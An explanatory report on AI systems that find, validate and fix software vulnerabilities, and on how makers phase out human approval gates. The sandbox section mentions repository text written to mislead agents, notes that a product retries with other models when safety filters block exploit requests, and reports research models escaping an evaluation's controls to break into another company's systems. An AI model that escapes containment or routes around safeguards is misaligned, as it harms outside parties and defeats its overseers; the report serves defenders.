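# Autonomous vulnerability remediation with exploit validation, and the stages of human approval

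## From a reported flaw to a working fix

Autonomous vulnerability remediation is the use of AI systems to find security flaws in software and remove them, or block attackers from using them, with little human work on each case. Many of these systems include exploit validation, a controlled test of whether an attacker could use a suspected flaw. After the fix, they run the same test again, which is called revalidation. Most of the systems stop at approval gates to wait for a person's decision, and makers often plan to remove these gates in stages.

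Interest in the idea has grown with the number of flaws. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 vulnerabilities published in 2026 by November 13. A second tracker had recorded 97,664, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching code with AI. No security team can read every entry on such a list, let alone fix every flaw.

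### The vocabulary

The examples use an invented case. A small volunteer project maintains a free library (a package of code that other programs reuse) that makes thumbnails of uploaded pictures. A hospital group uses the library on its public patient portal, where patients upload X-rays, and on an internal server that lays out the staff newsletter.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone break its security. *Vulnerabilities* (2022), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reprints a definition based on harm to confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (data stay unaltered) or availability (the service stays up). The thumbnail library reserves memory according to the size stated in the picture file, without checking it. A file with a false size makes the program write past the end of the reserved memory.

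An exploit is an input or sequence of actions that uses the vulnerability to cause a security failure. Here it would be a picture built so that the overwritten memory makes the server run an attacker's commands. A proof of concept (PoC) is a minimal input or script that only shows someone can trigger the flaw, such as a picture that makes the program crash. Usage varies, which matters when a maker advertises "validated" findings. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents on real vulnerabilities, counts inputs that cause reproducible crashes as PoCs. A crash shows that the flaw exists, but not that an attacker could take over the machine.

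Remediation means removing a vulnerability or the danger it poses. A patch changes the software to remove the flaw, for instance by making the library check the stated size. A mitigation blocks exploitation but leaves the flaw in place. For example, the hospital could switch off picture uploads or add a firewall rule that rejects suspicious files.

A sandbox is an isolated environment where code can run without reaching real systems, such as a throwaway copy of the portal that is cut off from the hospital's network and holds no patient data. An agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps to pursue a task. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent observes the current state, chooses an action, carries it out and reasons about the result. Given the thumbnail library, an agent might read the code, build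 the program, feed it a picture, read the error log and try a different picture, whereas a language model without tools could only give an opinion on the code.

### The labels that sort vulnerabilities

Security teams use four public labels to decide which vulnerabilities to handle first. The labels measure different things, but people often use one as if it were another.

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier names a publicly known flaw so that different parties can be sure they mean the same one. It does not indicate how dangerous the flaw is. The CVE Program authorises software makers, open-source projects, research groups and others to assign the identifiers.

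CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, rates severity from 0 to 10. In its current versions, a score from 7.0 to 8.9 is high and one of 9.0 or above is critical. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk." The score describes how much harm a flaw could do, whether or not anyone is trying to exploit it. It can also reflect missing information, because NIST's analysts assume the worst case where a published record lacks detail, and a record with no detail at all gets a 10.0. NIST (2026) announced in April that it would no longer analyse every CVE in its National Vulnerability Database, after submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. It also will not routinely add its own score where the organisation that submitted the CVE has supplied one, so a software maker's score for its own flaw may now be the only one available.

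The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that a vulnerability will be exploited in the next 30 days. In an example from GitHub (2024), a score of 90.534% at the 95th percentile means a 90.534% chance of exploitation in that period, which is higher than the chance for 95% of other vulnerabilities. The main reason to use EPSS is to save effort. According to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*, an organisation that fixes everything with a CVSS score of 7.0 or more can end up having to act on over half of all published CVEs. The company, which helps to build EPSS, measured the fifth version at 0.633 on a scale where random guessing would get about 0.025 and a perfect ranking 1.0. The previous version got 0.514 on the same data.

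The last label is a record of fact. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV). An entry needs a CVE identifier, reliable evidence that someone has used the flaw against a real system without permission, and a clear action that owners can take. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* counts failed attempts as exploitation, even those against a decoy machine, but a published PoC doesn't qualify by itself. Because of the third condition, a flaw that attackers are already using may be missing from the catalogue if nobody has a remedy to offer yet.

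The catalogue is short by design. When CISA set it up in 2021, it reasoned in *BOD 22-01* that attackers had used less than 4% of known vulnerabilities. VulnCheck now puts the share at about 1.4%, Cornelißen reports. Greig (2026) reports in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* that Google's threat researchers counted only 141 exploited vulnerabilities from January to August 2026, while monthly disclosures rose from about 5,000 to over 10,000. The two organisations evidently count exploitation differently, since 1.4% of the year's total would be well over a thousand. By either count, most published flaws are never used in a known attack, and a team that works through all flaws in order of severity will spend much of its time on these.

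### One flaw through six steps

The usual cycle is to find a flaw, rank it, prove it can be exploited, fix it, test again, and deploy the fix. Teams reorder and repeat these steps, but the thumbnail flaw can go through them in order.

A researcher builds the library with a sanitizer, a tool that adds extra memory checks, and then fuzzes it, which means feeding it large numbers of random and malformed inputs. After some hours, one picture triggers a memory error, and the researcher reports the flaw to the project. Traditionally, a maintainer then decided whether the report described a security flaw, a harmless bug or a misunderstanding, and whether to request a CVE identifier.

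Ranking happens at least twice, because the maintainers have one queue and the hospital has another. Suppose the flaw gets a CVSS score of 9.8. For the hospital that number is the same on both servers, although the portal faces the whole internet and the newsletter machine does not. CISA's directive of June 2026 on federal agencies' patching, BOD 26-04, deals with this by asking four yes-or-no questions. Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue? Can strangers reach the machine over a public network? Can attackers reliably automate the attack? Would success give them total control, or only partial? The directive doesn't bind a hospital, though CISA (2026) recommends the method to any organisation. If the thumbnail attack is automatable and gives total control, the decision table in CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* yields these deadlines:

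| Machine | Flaw not in KEV | Flaw in KEV |
|---|---|---|
| Public portal | 3 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| Internal newsletter server | 60 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |

Other organisations compute a score. *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026), guidance from Google's security consultancy Mandiant, gives a sample formula that averages severity, the machine's exposure and the threat, each on a scale of 0 to 100, with weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. Severity is the CVSS score times ten. The portal faces the internet and holds patients' data, so its exposure is 100, and the existence of a PoC sets the threat at 75. Its score is therefore 0.2 × 98 + 0.4 × 100 + 0.4 × 75, or 89.6. The newsletter server is internal and holds nothing sensitive, so its exposure is 25 and its score is 59.6. If the flaw's CVSS score were 7.2 instead of 9.8, the portal's score would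 be only 5.2 points lower. In the traditional process, a security manager chose the weights and made any exceptions.

The next step is to prove that the flaw is real. Someone runs the researcher's picture against the current version of the library in a sandbox, and the program crashes. For memory flaws, that result is hard to dispute. It is much less clear for a flaw such as a missing permission check, where nothing crashes and the tester has to know who should be allowed to see what. Czarniak advises automatically discarding an AI-generated finding if its test fails in the sandbox, which saves reviewers' time. But some real flaws will be discarded too, because an agent often can't tell whether a test failed because the flaw doesn't exist or because the test was badly built. Even a working PoC may not matter, since it may reach code that no user can reach, or need administrator access and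 give the attacker nothing further. A person used to decide where it was safe to run the test and whether a positive result mattered.

A fix may be small. Among the 920 real vulnerabilities that Shi and colleagues collected, the developers' own patch typically changed seven lines in one file, in codebases with a median of 613,227 lines, though the largest patch changed 3,988. The hard part is choosing which lines to change. For example, a maintainer could stop the researcher's file from crashing the program by rejecting every image above a modest size, but patients' X-rays would then fail to upload too. A semantically correct patch removes the flaw and keeps the program's intended behaviour, so writing one requires knowing what the developers intended.

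To retest, the maintainers run the old PoC and the project's ordinary tests on the new version. Czarniak recommends both checks for AI-written patches too, with an engineer reading the change before it is merged. Rerunning the PoC shows that one picture no longer causes a crash. A different picture might still cause one by another path, and the ordinary tests cover only behaviour that somebody thought to test. Traditionally, a reviewer judged whether the evidence was enough, then merged the patch or sent it back.

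The project now publishes a new version, but the flaw is still on both of the hospital's servers. Deployment means finding every machine that runs the library, installing the update and watching for trouble. Many organisations use a staged rollout, updating a small group of machines first and expanding only if nothing breaks. Operations staff choose the hour, the first group and when to roll back, and decide whether to apply a mitigation while waiting. Deadlines can leave less time for all of these steps. *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported one such deadline on a Tuesday in October 2026, in an order covering flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites.

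### Writing a patch and deploying one

"Remediation" can therefore mean either of two jobs, usually done by different people. The library's maintainers wrote new source code, while the hospital installed somebody else's code or blocked the attack without it. Czarniak makes the same distinction between product security, for an organisation's own code, and enterprise vulnerability management, for known CVEs in software it has bought. A product that "remediates autonomously" may do either job, and a buyer can infer little about one from a claim about the other.

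New patches, deployments and mitigations fail in different ways. A newly written patch can stop the PoC but leave the flaw open to other inputs, or it can close the flaw but break something users rely on. A reviewer can in principle catch both errors in the code before anyone runs it. A deployment can fail even with a perfect patch, because the inventory omits a machine, the update conflicts with another program, or the restart takes the patient portal down on a busy morning. A mitigation may block one route to the flaw and miss another. Any fix may also come too late, after attackers have already broken in. Mascellino (2026) notes in *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* that a fix rarely removes an intruder. For this reason, BOD 26-04 attaches a forensic check to some of its three-day deadlines.

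The approvals also differ, because a bad patch harms nobody until it is merged, while a person who approves a deployment authorises a change to live machines and has to know what depends on them. Sometimes the right action is not to patch. Under the June directive, agencies may meet the three-day deadline by fixing vulnerable equipment, disabling it or taking it off the internet, according to Satter (2026), in *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*. Czarniak would limit agents in a development pipeline to proposing changes for review. On live systems, Czarniak would have automated containment follow fixed, pre-tested procedures and confine AI to analysis and advice.

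The public labels mostly help with deployment. A flaw that a company discovers in its own unreleased code normally has no CVE identifier, and therefore no EPSS score or entry in the KEV catalogue, so the company must rank it another way. Research tests mostly cover the earlier work of finding and fixing flaws. Shi and colleagues have agents find a flaw, produce a PoC and write a patch, which must then defeat the PoC and pass the developers' tests. Their test doesn't include installing the patch, so a high score is good evidence that an agent can write patches but almost no evidence that it can roll them out across a thousand machines.

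### Kinds of evidence

Documents from a system's makers describe how they built it and what they intended, but don't establish how well it performs. Controlled tests measure performance on flaws and under conditions that researchers chose. Nie and colleagues reviewed 100 papers on security agents and found that the assessment methods are often too different to compare. They also note that success at a task doesn't show whether the agent stayed within its permitted scope. Records of use come from real software, but the operator generally decides what to count and publish. An incident report can prove that a kind of failure happens, but not how often. Studies of human reviewers measure how many bad changes people catch, and therefore how much protection an approval gate provides.

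## How published systems find, rank and prove vulnerabilities

An agent works more like a person reviewing code than like the researcher who fuzzed the thumbnail library without having to understand it. The agent reads the program, forms a hypothesis about what could go wrong, and runs a small test of it. Google, OpenAI and the security company Quarkslab have published descriptions of agents that work this way. Qualys, which sells vulnerability management to large organisations, describes a system that instead starts from publicly known flaws and tests whether an attacker could exploit them on a customer's live machines.

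### Reading code and testing hypotheses

Google's Big Sleep is one of the older systems. It began as Project Naptime, a framework from Project Zero, the Google team that hunts for unknown flaws. According to Security Boulevard's *Google’s Project Naptime Aims for AI-Based Vulnerability Research* (2024), the team wanted language models to follow the "iterative, hypothesis-driven approach" of human researchers. MediaPost's *Google Software Engineers Can Take A Nap While Software Solves Problems* describes two of the model's tools, a code browser for navigating a program and a Python tool for running scripts in a sandbox.

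Project Zero and Google DeepMind then developed Naptime into Big Sleep. Its first real find was a stack buffer underflow in SQLite, a widely used database engine. The flaw meant the program could touch memory just before the start of the area it had reserved. Google Project Zero (2024) reported it in early October to SQLite's developers, who fixed it the same day. Google's researchers couldn't find the flaw with traditional fuzzing, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Says Its AI Found SQLite Vulnerability That Fuzzing Missed*.

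A key idea behind Big Sleep is to search for variants of known flaws. Willison, in *From Naptime to Big Sleep*, quotes the team's reasoning that attackers keep exploiting variants of flaws that developers have already patched, and that fuzzing is failing to catch them. If the thumbnail project has fixed its size check for one picture format, an agent can read that patch and look for the same mistake in the code for every other format. This is easier than searching with no clue, because the patch shows what the error looks like. Clues can also come from outside the code. Google Cloud announced in July 2025 that Big Sleep, combined with intelligence about attackers' activities, had helped to foil an attempt to exploit a flaw. *From AI Agents to RCE* (Lair, 2026) notes that Big Sleep is an internal Google tool, so outsiders can't check much of this.

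OpenAI has published more detail about Codex Security, which grew out of a private beta called Aardvark. OpenAI's *Codex Security* describes it as a research preview for ChatGPT's Enterprise, Edu, Business and Pro customers. A scan begins with a threat model, a short summary of how the program works and where an attacker could get at it. The agent drafts it and the customer can edit it. OpenAI's *Improving the threat model* recommends covering where untrusted data enters, the assumptions about who may do what, the sensitive data and the areas to review first. For the hospital's portal, the threat model might list picture uploads as an entry point and include the rule that patients may open only their own X-rays.

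Four more phases follow in a fixed order, according to OpenAI's *Run a Codex Security scan*. In finding discovery, the agent looks for broken security controls and ways an attacker's input could reach a sensitive operation. In validation, it tests each candidate or checks it another way. In attack-path analysis, it assesses whether an attacker could realistically reach the flaw and how much harm would follow. It writes the report in the final phase.

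OpenAI's *Why Codex Security Doesn’t Include a SAST Report* (2026) gives the example of a web application that receives a redirect address, checks it against a list of approved patterns, decodes it, and then sends the user there. Because the check comes before the decoding, the browser may open a different address from the one the program approved. Express, a popular web framework, had a flaw of this type in 2024. To test for such a flaw, the agent can extract the few lines that handle the address and write a small fuzzer for them. It can also restate the problem as logical constraints and pass them to z3, a program that searches for values that satisfy them all. If z3 finds an address that passes the check but still leads somewhere forbidden, the agent can try it in a sandbox.

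Google's CodeMender does similar work in three stages: find, verify and fix. By default it scans a codebase file by file, but Google Cloud also documents a faster single-session scan and a scan of only modified files. The *CodeMender overview* from Google Cloud describes a hosted agent that does the reasoning and a client on the customer's machine that reads files, compiles code and runs tests. The customer is therefore responsible for the environment where exploits run. OpenAI's cloud product instead makes a temporary copy of the code in a container (an isolated, disposable environment) and runs its tests there.

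CodeMender's results also depend on which models a customer can use. Safety filters in some of Google's general models can block requests to write an exploit, even for defensive purposes. CodeMender then retries with a specialised security model, or with a weaker general model if the customer lacks access to the specialised one. Google Cloud advises using a security model for verification, but offers those models only through a restricted access programme. Two customers who run the same command on the same code may therefore be able to prove different numbers of flaws. Google Cloud also warns that results will vary for programming languages outside the default list, and it publishes no formal evaluations by language.

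### Combining agents with older tools

Static analysis examines code without running it. The common security version, static application security testing (SAST), follows untrusted data through a program and flags any that reaches a dangerous operation without passing through a check. SAST is good at finding known patterns and gives the same result every time, but it is much worse at judging whether a check works, as in OpenAI's redirect example.

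The makers of these systems disagree about whether an agent should start from a static analyser's alarms. CodeMender can import findings from other scanners and verify them. OpenAI decided against this for Codex Security for three reasons: the agent would spend too much time where the scanner had already looked, it would inherit the scanner's assumptions about which checks work, and OpenAI could no longer tell what the agent had found by itself. Only the first two reasons bear on a customer's security, since customers don't need to know which tool found a bug. They are good reasons to run one scan without the alarms, but not to discard them. OpenAI doesn't recommend discarding them either. Its *FAQ* presents Codex Security as a complement to static analysis (SAST), and a separate example it published for developers runs static scanners first and gives the results to a team of agents.

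OpenAI's help page for Codex Security says that the product uses language-model reasoning and tools "rather than fuzzing or signature-based scanning", but OpenAI's March 2026 article describes small fuzzers that the agent writes. The two are compatible if the help page refers to long fuzzing campaigns against a whole program. For such campaigns, someone has to write a fuzzing harness, which is code that feeds inputs to the part under test. An agent that can write a small harness for ten suspicious lines makes fuzzing practical where nobody would have bothered to write one.

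The research version of CodeMender used a wider set of older tools. Popa and Flynn (2025), in *Introducing CodeMender*, list static analysis, fuzzing, constraint solvers like z3, dynamic analysis (observing a program as it runs) and differential testing (comparing the behaviour of two versions). They also describe a case in which a crash report wasn't enough to guide a fix. The report pointed to a heap buffer overflow, an error like the one in the thumbnail library, but the actual mistake was in how the program kept track of nested elements while reading an XML file. A sanitizer can report where memory went wrong, but the cause still has to be traced from there, which CodeMender's agent did with a debugger and a code search tool.

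### Quarkslab's researcher in the middle

Codex Security mostly involves people at the two ends of a scan. They can correct the threat model beforehand, and they review findings and proposed patches afterwards. Quarkslab built a workflow in which a researcher takes part throughout. Lair describes five steps:

1. Map the code as a graph that agents can query, survey the target and cut it into slices.
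2. Analyse the slices for possible flaws.
3. Sort the candidates and write PoCs for them.
4. Look for flaws that an attacker could chain together.
5. Develop a working exploit.

The agents propose lines of attack, follow the code paths and write the PoCs. The researcher checks "every step that matters", confirms or rejects leads, and decides which deserve more time. Quarkslab tried the workflow on FreeRDP, an open-source program for controlling another computer remotely, and found two flaws that, chained together, let an attacker run code on the user's machine.

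Lair's main argument for this arrangement is that it reduces the time researchers spend checking results. If a tool reports only a conclusion, a researcher has to redo the work to find out whether it is true, so plausible but false reports waste a lot of time. Lair cites the volunteers who maintain curl, a widely used data transfer tool. The share of reports to them that described real vulnerabilities fell from above 15% to below 5%, and each bad report could take hours to dismiss. A researcher who has followed an investigation from the start can judge its result faster and can stop a bad line of inquiry before the agents spend a day on it.

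However, one researcher can follow only a limited number of investigations. Quarkslab accepts this limit because it audits unfamiliar programs in depth, whereas a company that wants to check every code change needs a system that runs unattended most of the time. Lair makes a similar comparison with the entrants in the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government competition. Those systems relied on an existing fuzzing harness, and the judges scored them on running without human help. The part of FreeRDP that interested Quarkslab had no harness.

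### Ranking before and after the proof

Proving a vulnerability takes time, so a system that finds many candidates has to choose which to test. According to OpenAI's FAQ, the model first ranks likely issues, then tries to reproduce them. OpenAI's *Codex Security plugin* describes a version that runs inside a developer's own session and rates severity after validation, only for findings that pass. Ranking before validation saves computing time but relies on weaker evidence, and a real flaw ranked near the bottom may never be tested.

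OpenAI has released the instructions for its attack-path analysis. In the copy on Tessl, a registry of instructions for agents, the agent first establishes whether the code is part of a real product or production process. It then collects facts about exposure, privileges, sensitive data and existing protections. It must find the strongest evidence against its own view of the flaw before it estimates impact and likelihood. A separate final step applies fixed policy rules to the result. In a later copy on skills.sh, the agent must also identify the attacker, the entry point and the exact security boundary that the attack would cross. Requiring counterevidence is a sensible precaution, since a model that has just found a flaw can easily produce an argument for its importance.

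This analysis takes its evidence from the code repository, which seriously limits ranking because a repository seldom shows whether the hospital's firewall blocks a route or which server holds patient records. The customer can add these facts to the threat model. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, Codex Security can also refine the threat model for later scans when a user changes a finding's rating. But if a developer wrongly marks an important flaw as minor, later scans may repeat the mistake.

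Google uses Wiz, its cloud security product, to add facts about live deployments to CodeMender's findings (Gerstenhaber and Viernickel, 2026, *Now in preview*). Qualys starts with such facts. *Meet Agent Val* lists the inputs to Qualys' selection: the company's own risk score, current threat intelligence, how exposed each machine is, whether CISA has catalogued the flaw as exploited, and whether an exploit is available. The risk score takes account of business context, such as a machine's value to the customer. Qualys doesn't give the weights.

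Multiplying such inputs can show how they interact. Suppose the hospital has two new findings, with all numbers invented. One, in a document converter that came with the billing system, has a CVSS score of 9.8, and attackers around the world are very likely to exploit it within a month. But the hospital has switched the converter off, and its security team estimates only a 2% chance that an attacker could reach it. The other, in the portal's appointment page, lets patients see one another's appointments. It has a moderate CVSS score of 6.5 and attracts little interest from attackers, but anyone with an account can reach it.

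| Factor, from 0 to 1 | Converter flaw | Appointment flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Severity (CVSS score divided by 10) | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| Likelihood that attackers exploit it somewhere | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Exposure at this hospital | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Business value of the affected system | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| **All four multiplied** | **0.0157** | **0.0455** |
| **Simple average** | **0.70** | **0.61** |

The converter flaw is worse on three of the four factors, but the appointment flaw scores almost three times as high when the team multiplies the factors. Averaging them reverses the order, because the converter flaw's high scores on severity and value make up for an exposure close to zero. The Mandiant formula in the previous section is a weighted average, so it can have the same problem. Multiplication fits this case better because an attacker can't use a flaw they can't reach.

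The result depends heavily on the guess for the converter's exposure. If the exposure is above about 0.058, the converter's flaw ranks first. If an update has switched the converter back on without anyone noticing, the exposure is 1.00 and the flaw scores 0.784, about 17 times the other flaw's score. Severity and likelihood come from public sources that many people check, but exposure comes from the hospital's own records, which may be out of date. Testing whether an attacker can actually reach the flaw could therefore be more useful than a better formula.

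### Proof in a rebuilt copy

Codex Security and CodeMender rebuild all or part of the target in a sandbox and attack the copy. To prove a memory flaw, the agent must find an input that crashes the program or triggers a sanitizer. To prove that a permission check is missing, it must show that a security rule can be broken. For example, a test could log in as one patient and request another patient's X-ray, and the flaw is real if the request succeeds. Such a test is reliable only if the rule is correct. If the threat model omits that doctors may open their patients' X-rays, the agent may treat a doctor's access as proof of a flaw, even though the feature works as intended.

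OpenAI's published instructions for this phase, *validation*, tell the agent to use the strongest realistic method. The agent first writes down up to five criteria for the candidate vulnerability. For a suspected memory flaw, it tries to build a debug version of the program and make it crash. If that doesn't work, it can add a sanitizer or trace the program in a debugger. It can also adapt an existing project test, or send input through an interface that real users have, such as a web page or a file reader. When none of this is practical, the agent rereads the code and records exactly what it could not prove.

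"Validated" can therefore cover evidence of very different strength. In the cloud product, according to OpenAI's FAQ, the label means that the agent reproduced the problem in a clean container. Under the published instructions, a careful reading of the code can also be enough for a finding to pass validation. OpenAI requires the agent to record its method and to set its confidence from the evidence, "not from how dangerous the bug class sounds." A buyer should check the recorded method for each finding as well as the label.

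Failed tests need to be interpreted as carefully as successful ones, because the agent may not have managed to build the program, or the program may need a database that isn't there. OpenAI's instructions forbid treating such setup problems as evidence against a flaw, and in the cloud product a finding that can't be reproduced stays on the list as unvalidated. Similarly, CodeMender keeps a finding open if verification reaches its time limit without an answer. Both approaches are more cautious than Mandiant's advice to discard any AI-generated finding that fails its sandbox test, but they leave people with a longer list to read.

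Google Cloud promises to "eliminate false positives" on its product page, *Protect codebases at machine speed*, but only to reduce them in the technical overview. The second claim is more credible, because an exploit that works in a sandbox can still fail against the program as people run it. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that false positives had fallen by more than 50% during Codex Security's beta. Without the starting rate, customers can't tell from that figure how many false positives to expect.

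Running exploits in a sandbox is still risky. The code under test may be malicious or contain text written to mislead the agent, which is why OpenAI's example for developers tells agents to treat everything in a repository as evidence and never as instructions. The sandbox may also offer less protection than its owner thinks. CodeMender turns its sandbox on by default, but a user can switch off the sandbox, the confirmation prompts, and the warning about running without them. Isolation can also fail. OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook* acknowledges that the company's research models escaped the controls of an evaluation in July 2026 and broke into parts of another company's systems.

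### A harmless check on the live system

Qualys launched Agent Val in March 2026 to test real machines. The system's two main parts are Agent Val, which chooses what to test and what to do about the result, and TruConfirm, which runs the test. Qualys divides the process into four steps.

Agent Val first selects which exposures to test by applying the ranking inputs to everything a customer's scanners have reported. According to Qualys, this often leaves fewer than ten exposures, each a flaw that attackers are exploiting somewhere and that affects one of the customer's most valuable systems. Testing so few targets makes sense on live machines because every test carries some risk.

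In the second step, TruConfirm tries to prove that a vulnerability can be exploited. It enters by the same route as an attacker but replaces the harmful part of the attack with a harmless action that it can observe. Qualys names three ways to observe it. TruConfirm can examine the machine's direct response, or listen for a callback, in which the target shows that it followed the instruction by contacting an outside server. It can also use "cryptographic verification", which probably means that the target has to return a value it could produce only by processing the test. Help Net Security's *Qualys Agent Val validates exploitability and cuts remediation noise* lists three possible results: the attack path is open, a security control blocks it, or the attacker can't reach it.

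Some flaws suit this method better than others. Log4Shell, a flaw in a Java logging library, let an attacker make a program look up and run code, so a tester could request a harmless lookup and wait for the callback. EternalBlue, an exploit for Windows file sharing, corrupts memory, which can crash a server even when done carefully. Qualys reports a machine as exploitable through EternalBlue only if an old version of the file-sharing protocol is switched on and exposed. This configuration check is useful, but it can't be the whole proof, because a patched machine can have the old protocol switched on and still resist EternalBlue.

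The third step is to reduce the risk. Agent Val chooses between installing a patch, applying a mitigation, and applying a mitigation now and a patch later. Mitigations include adding firewall rules, switching off a service and isolating the machine from the network. To help with the choice, Qualys estimates how likely each patch is to break something, using records from more than 140 million deployed patches. The announcement describes Agent Val as deciding and applying these measures, but the product documentation, Qualys' *Agent Val*, states that the customer's team reviews and approves remediation decisions.

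In the last step, revalidation, TruConfirm repeats the same attack path against the same machine. If the attack no longer works, Agent Val marks the finding "Exploit Ruled Out" and lowers the risk score. This is better than closing a ticket because somebody reported installing a patch, since the installation may have failed or the machine may not have been restarted. But like rerunning a PoC, repeating the attack shows only that one route is closed, from one starting point, at one moment, so the label is stronger than the evidence supports.

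Much of what Qualys publishes about results is marketing. Qualys claims in its announcement that the system reduces "remediation noise" by 95%, but its example, a fall from 62.5 million raw findings to 150,000 confirmed ones, would be a reduction of 99.8%. Help Net Security's report of the launch gives the figure as "90%+". None of these numbers comes with a description of the customers or the method, or with a count of the real dangers among the discarded findings, which a hospital would most want to know. Claims that the system cuts the time to fix a flaw by 60% to 70% lack the same details.

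Qualys's safety claims are more specific. It says in its documentation that the checks write nothing to disk and that "No data leaves your systems". The second claim can't be literally true of a callback, because the target sends a signal to the outside. The signal needn't contain any patient data, so Qualys may mean only that customers' data stay in their systems. A careful buyer would still ask what the callback contains and whether the hospital's network monitors will flag it as an attack.

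### What each kind of proof can establish

When the researcher first suspected the thumbnail flaw, it had no CVE identifier and nobody had written a test for it. Before the project released the code, an agent with a sandbox could read the library's code, try hundreds of dangerous pictures, crash the program each time and trace the crash to the missing check. TruConfirm, by contrast, relies on checks for particular known flaws, and at launch it covered just over 1,600 CVEs, a tiny fraction of those published in 2026 alone. Qualys can argue that attackers use only a small share of published flaws, so it only needs to cover that share well. Its documentation also lists customers' own applications within Agent Val's scope, but does not explain how a check for an unpublished flaw would work.

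Live checks can also come too late. Qualys argues for faster defence by citing Mandiant's estimate that in 2024 attackers began exploiting flaws, on average, one day before a patch existed. Nobody can write a check for a flaw before learning about it, so live validation doesn't help in the early days of such an attack. It becomes useful later, when thousands of organisations are trying to work out whether they are still vulnerable.

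After the flaw becomes public, the hospital also needs to know whether an attacker can use it against the portal today. A sandbox test of the library can't show this, because the portal may run a different version, a firewall may reject the malicious picture, or the server's build of the library may have protections that a debug build lacks. A test of the live portal reflects all of these conditions, including undocumented settings. In the ranking example, the team could replace its 2% guess about the converter with an observed result.

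A sandbox can come closer to this if the copy is realistic. OpenAI offers to validate findings "directly in the context of the running system" when a customer has set up a suitable environment. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* says the whole process requires isolated environments that a team can recreate reliably. But these take a lot of work to build, and a copy of the portal starts to go out of date as soon as an administrator changes a setting on the original.

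Sandbox and live tests put different people at risk. A sandbox test that goes wrong normally destroys only a disposable copy, though the harm can spread if the exploit escapes or the copy contains real passwords. Mistakes in a live test can take the patient portal offline. Even a successful live test produces sensitive material, because Qualys supplies a step-by-step reconstruction of the attack, and an intruder who found that file could use it to break into the hospital's systems. A validation system that can reach every important machine is also an attractive target.

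Sandbox validation is the better choice for unknown flaws in one's own code, and often the only one. A live check for known flaws in installed software gives evidence that a sandbox can't, as long as the check is as harmless as its maker claims. Makers are beginning to combine the two methods. Google uses CodeMender's sandbox tests alongside Wiz's testing agent, which shows whether an attacker could exploit a flaw in a deployed application. OpenAI's playbook calls for an independent retest of each fix after deployment, but it describes the connection needed for that retest as a "proposed custom integration", so customers who want the retest currently have to build the connection themselves.

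## How published systems move from supervised to automatic action

Proof that a flaw is exploitable doesn't settle who may fix it. Most makers let customers remove approval gates gradually, for chosen kinds of action and chosen systems. This is progressive automation. Makers divide the process differently, but most of their descriptions fit four stages, which the hospital's computers can illustrate:

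1. The system recommends. It reports that the portal runs the flawed thumbnail library and suggests an update, and staff do the rest.
2. The system prepares each fix and a person approves it. The update is ready to install, but the portal doesn't change until an administrator agrees.
3. The system acts alone on a defined low-risk class. It updates browsers on office computers without asking, but still has to ask about the portal.
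4. The system acts by default. It updates the portal too, and people handle only the exceptions.

During the first two stages, the system is in supervised learning mode, in which it proposes and people decide each case. This mode is unrelated to the machine-learning technique of the same name.

### Who learns in learn mode

In June 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS, 2026) announced a preview of AWS Continuum for selected customers. Continuum finds flaws, proves them in a sandbox and proposes fixes. It starts in "learn mode", in which a person reviews its recommendations and the reasoning behind them. According to AWS, customers can move it to "enforce mode" as they gain confidence, allowing it to carry out more of the remediation automatically within categories and risk profiles they define. Cogent, which sells AI agents for vulnerability management, uses the term "earned autonomy", and government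 agencies use "graduated autonomy".

AWS's account of the two modes mentions only the customer's growing confidence. It doesn't claim that the system improves by watching what people approve, although the name "learn mode" suggests this. AWS says in its FAQ that Continuum's penetration-testing service, which attacks a customer's applications to find weaknesses, doesn't use customer data to train models. The service does adapt to an application's documents and code, but not to people's approvals. Cogent claims that its system learns from the outcomes of its fixes, but only at its highest level, where people no longer approve individual fixes. OpenAI's Codex Security comes closer to learning from approvals, since users' corrections can change its threat model, but they don't change its permission to act.

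Whether the system learns from approvals matters when a customer considers removing an approval step. A system that doesn't learn is as error-prone after six months of approvals as it was on the first day, though the customer knows more about it. If the system does learn, its early results come from a version that has since changed, perhaps for the better.

### Cogent's six levels

The most detailed public scheme is Cogent's *Autonomy levels in vulnerability management*, which runs from Level 0 to Level 5.

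| Level | What the system does alone | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Manual | Scans for flaws | Investigate, assign, fix and check |
| 1. AI-assisted investigation | Filters out false positives, identifies owners, assesses exploitability | Set priorities, write and assign tickets |
| 2. Supervised workflow automation | Drafts tickets with instructions and a proposed deadline | Approve each ticket, then make the fix |
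| 3. Manual remediation | Prepares fixes; sends pre-approved kinds of ticket and closes them once it has verified the fix | Review and apply each fix |
| 4. Supervised autonomous remediation | Applies fixes to development, staging and test systems | Approve every fix to production systems |
| 5. Self-healing | Applies fixes everywhere, including production | Watch dashboards, investigate anomalies, override |

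Level 3 removes the first human approval, the one for paperwork such as tickets. A wrong ticket wastes an engineer's time but doesn't change any server. At Level 4, a wrong fix can break a test machine, and only at Level 5 can an unapproved fix take down a system that customers use. The order of the levels is more helpful than their names. The system starts to prepare fixes itself at the level called "manual remediation", so buyers should compare products by what they do rather than by these labels.

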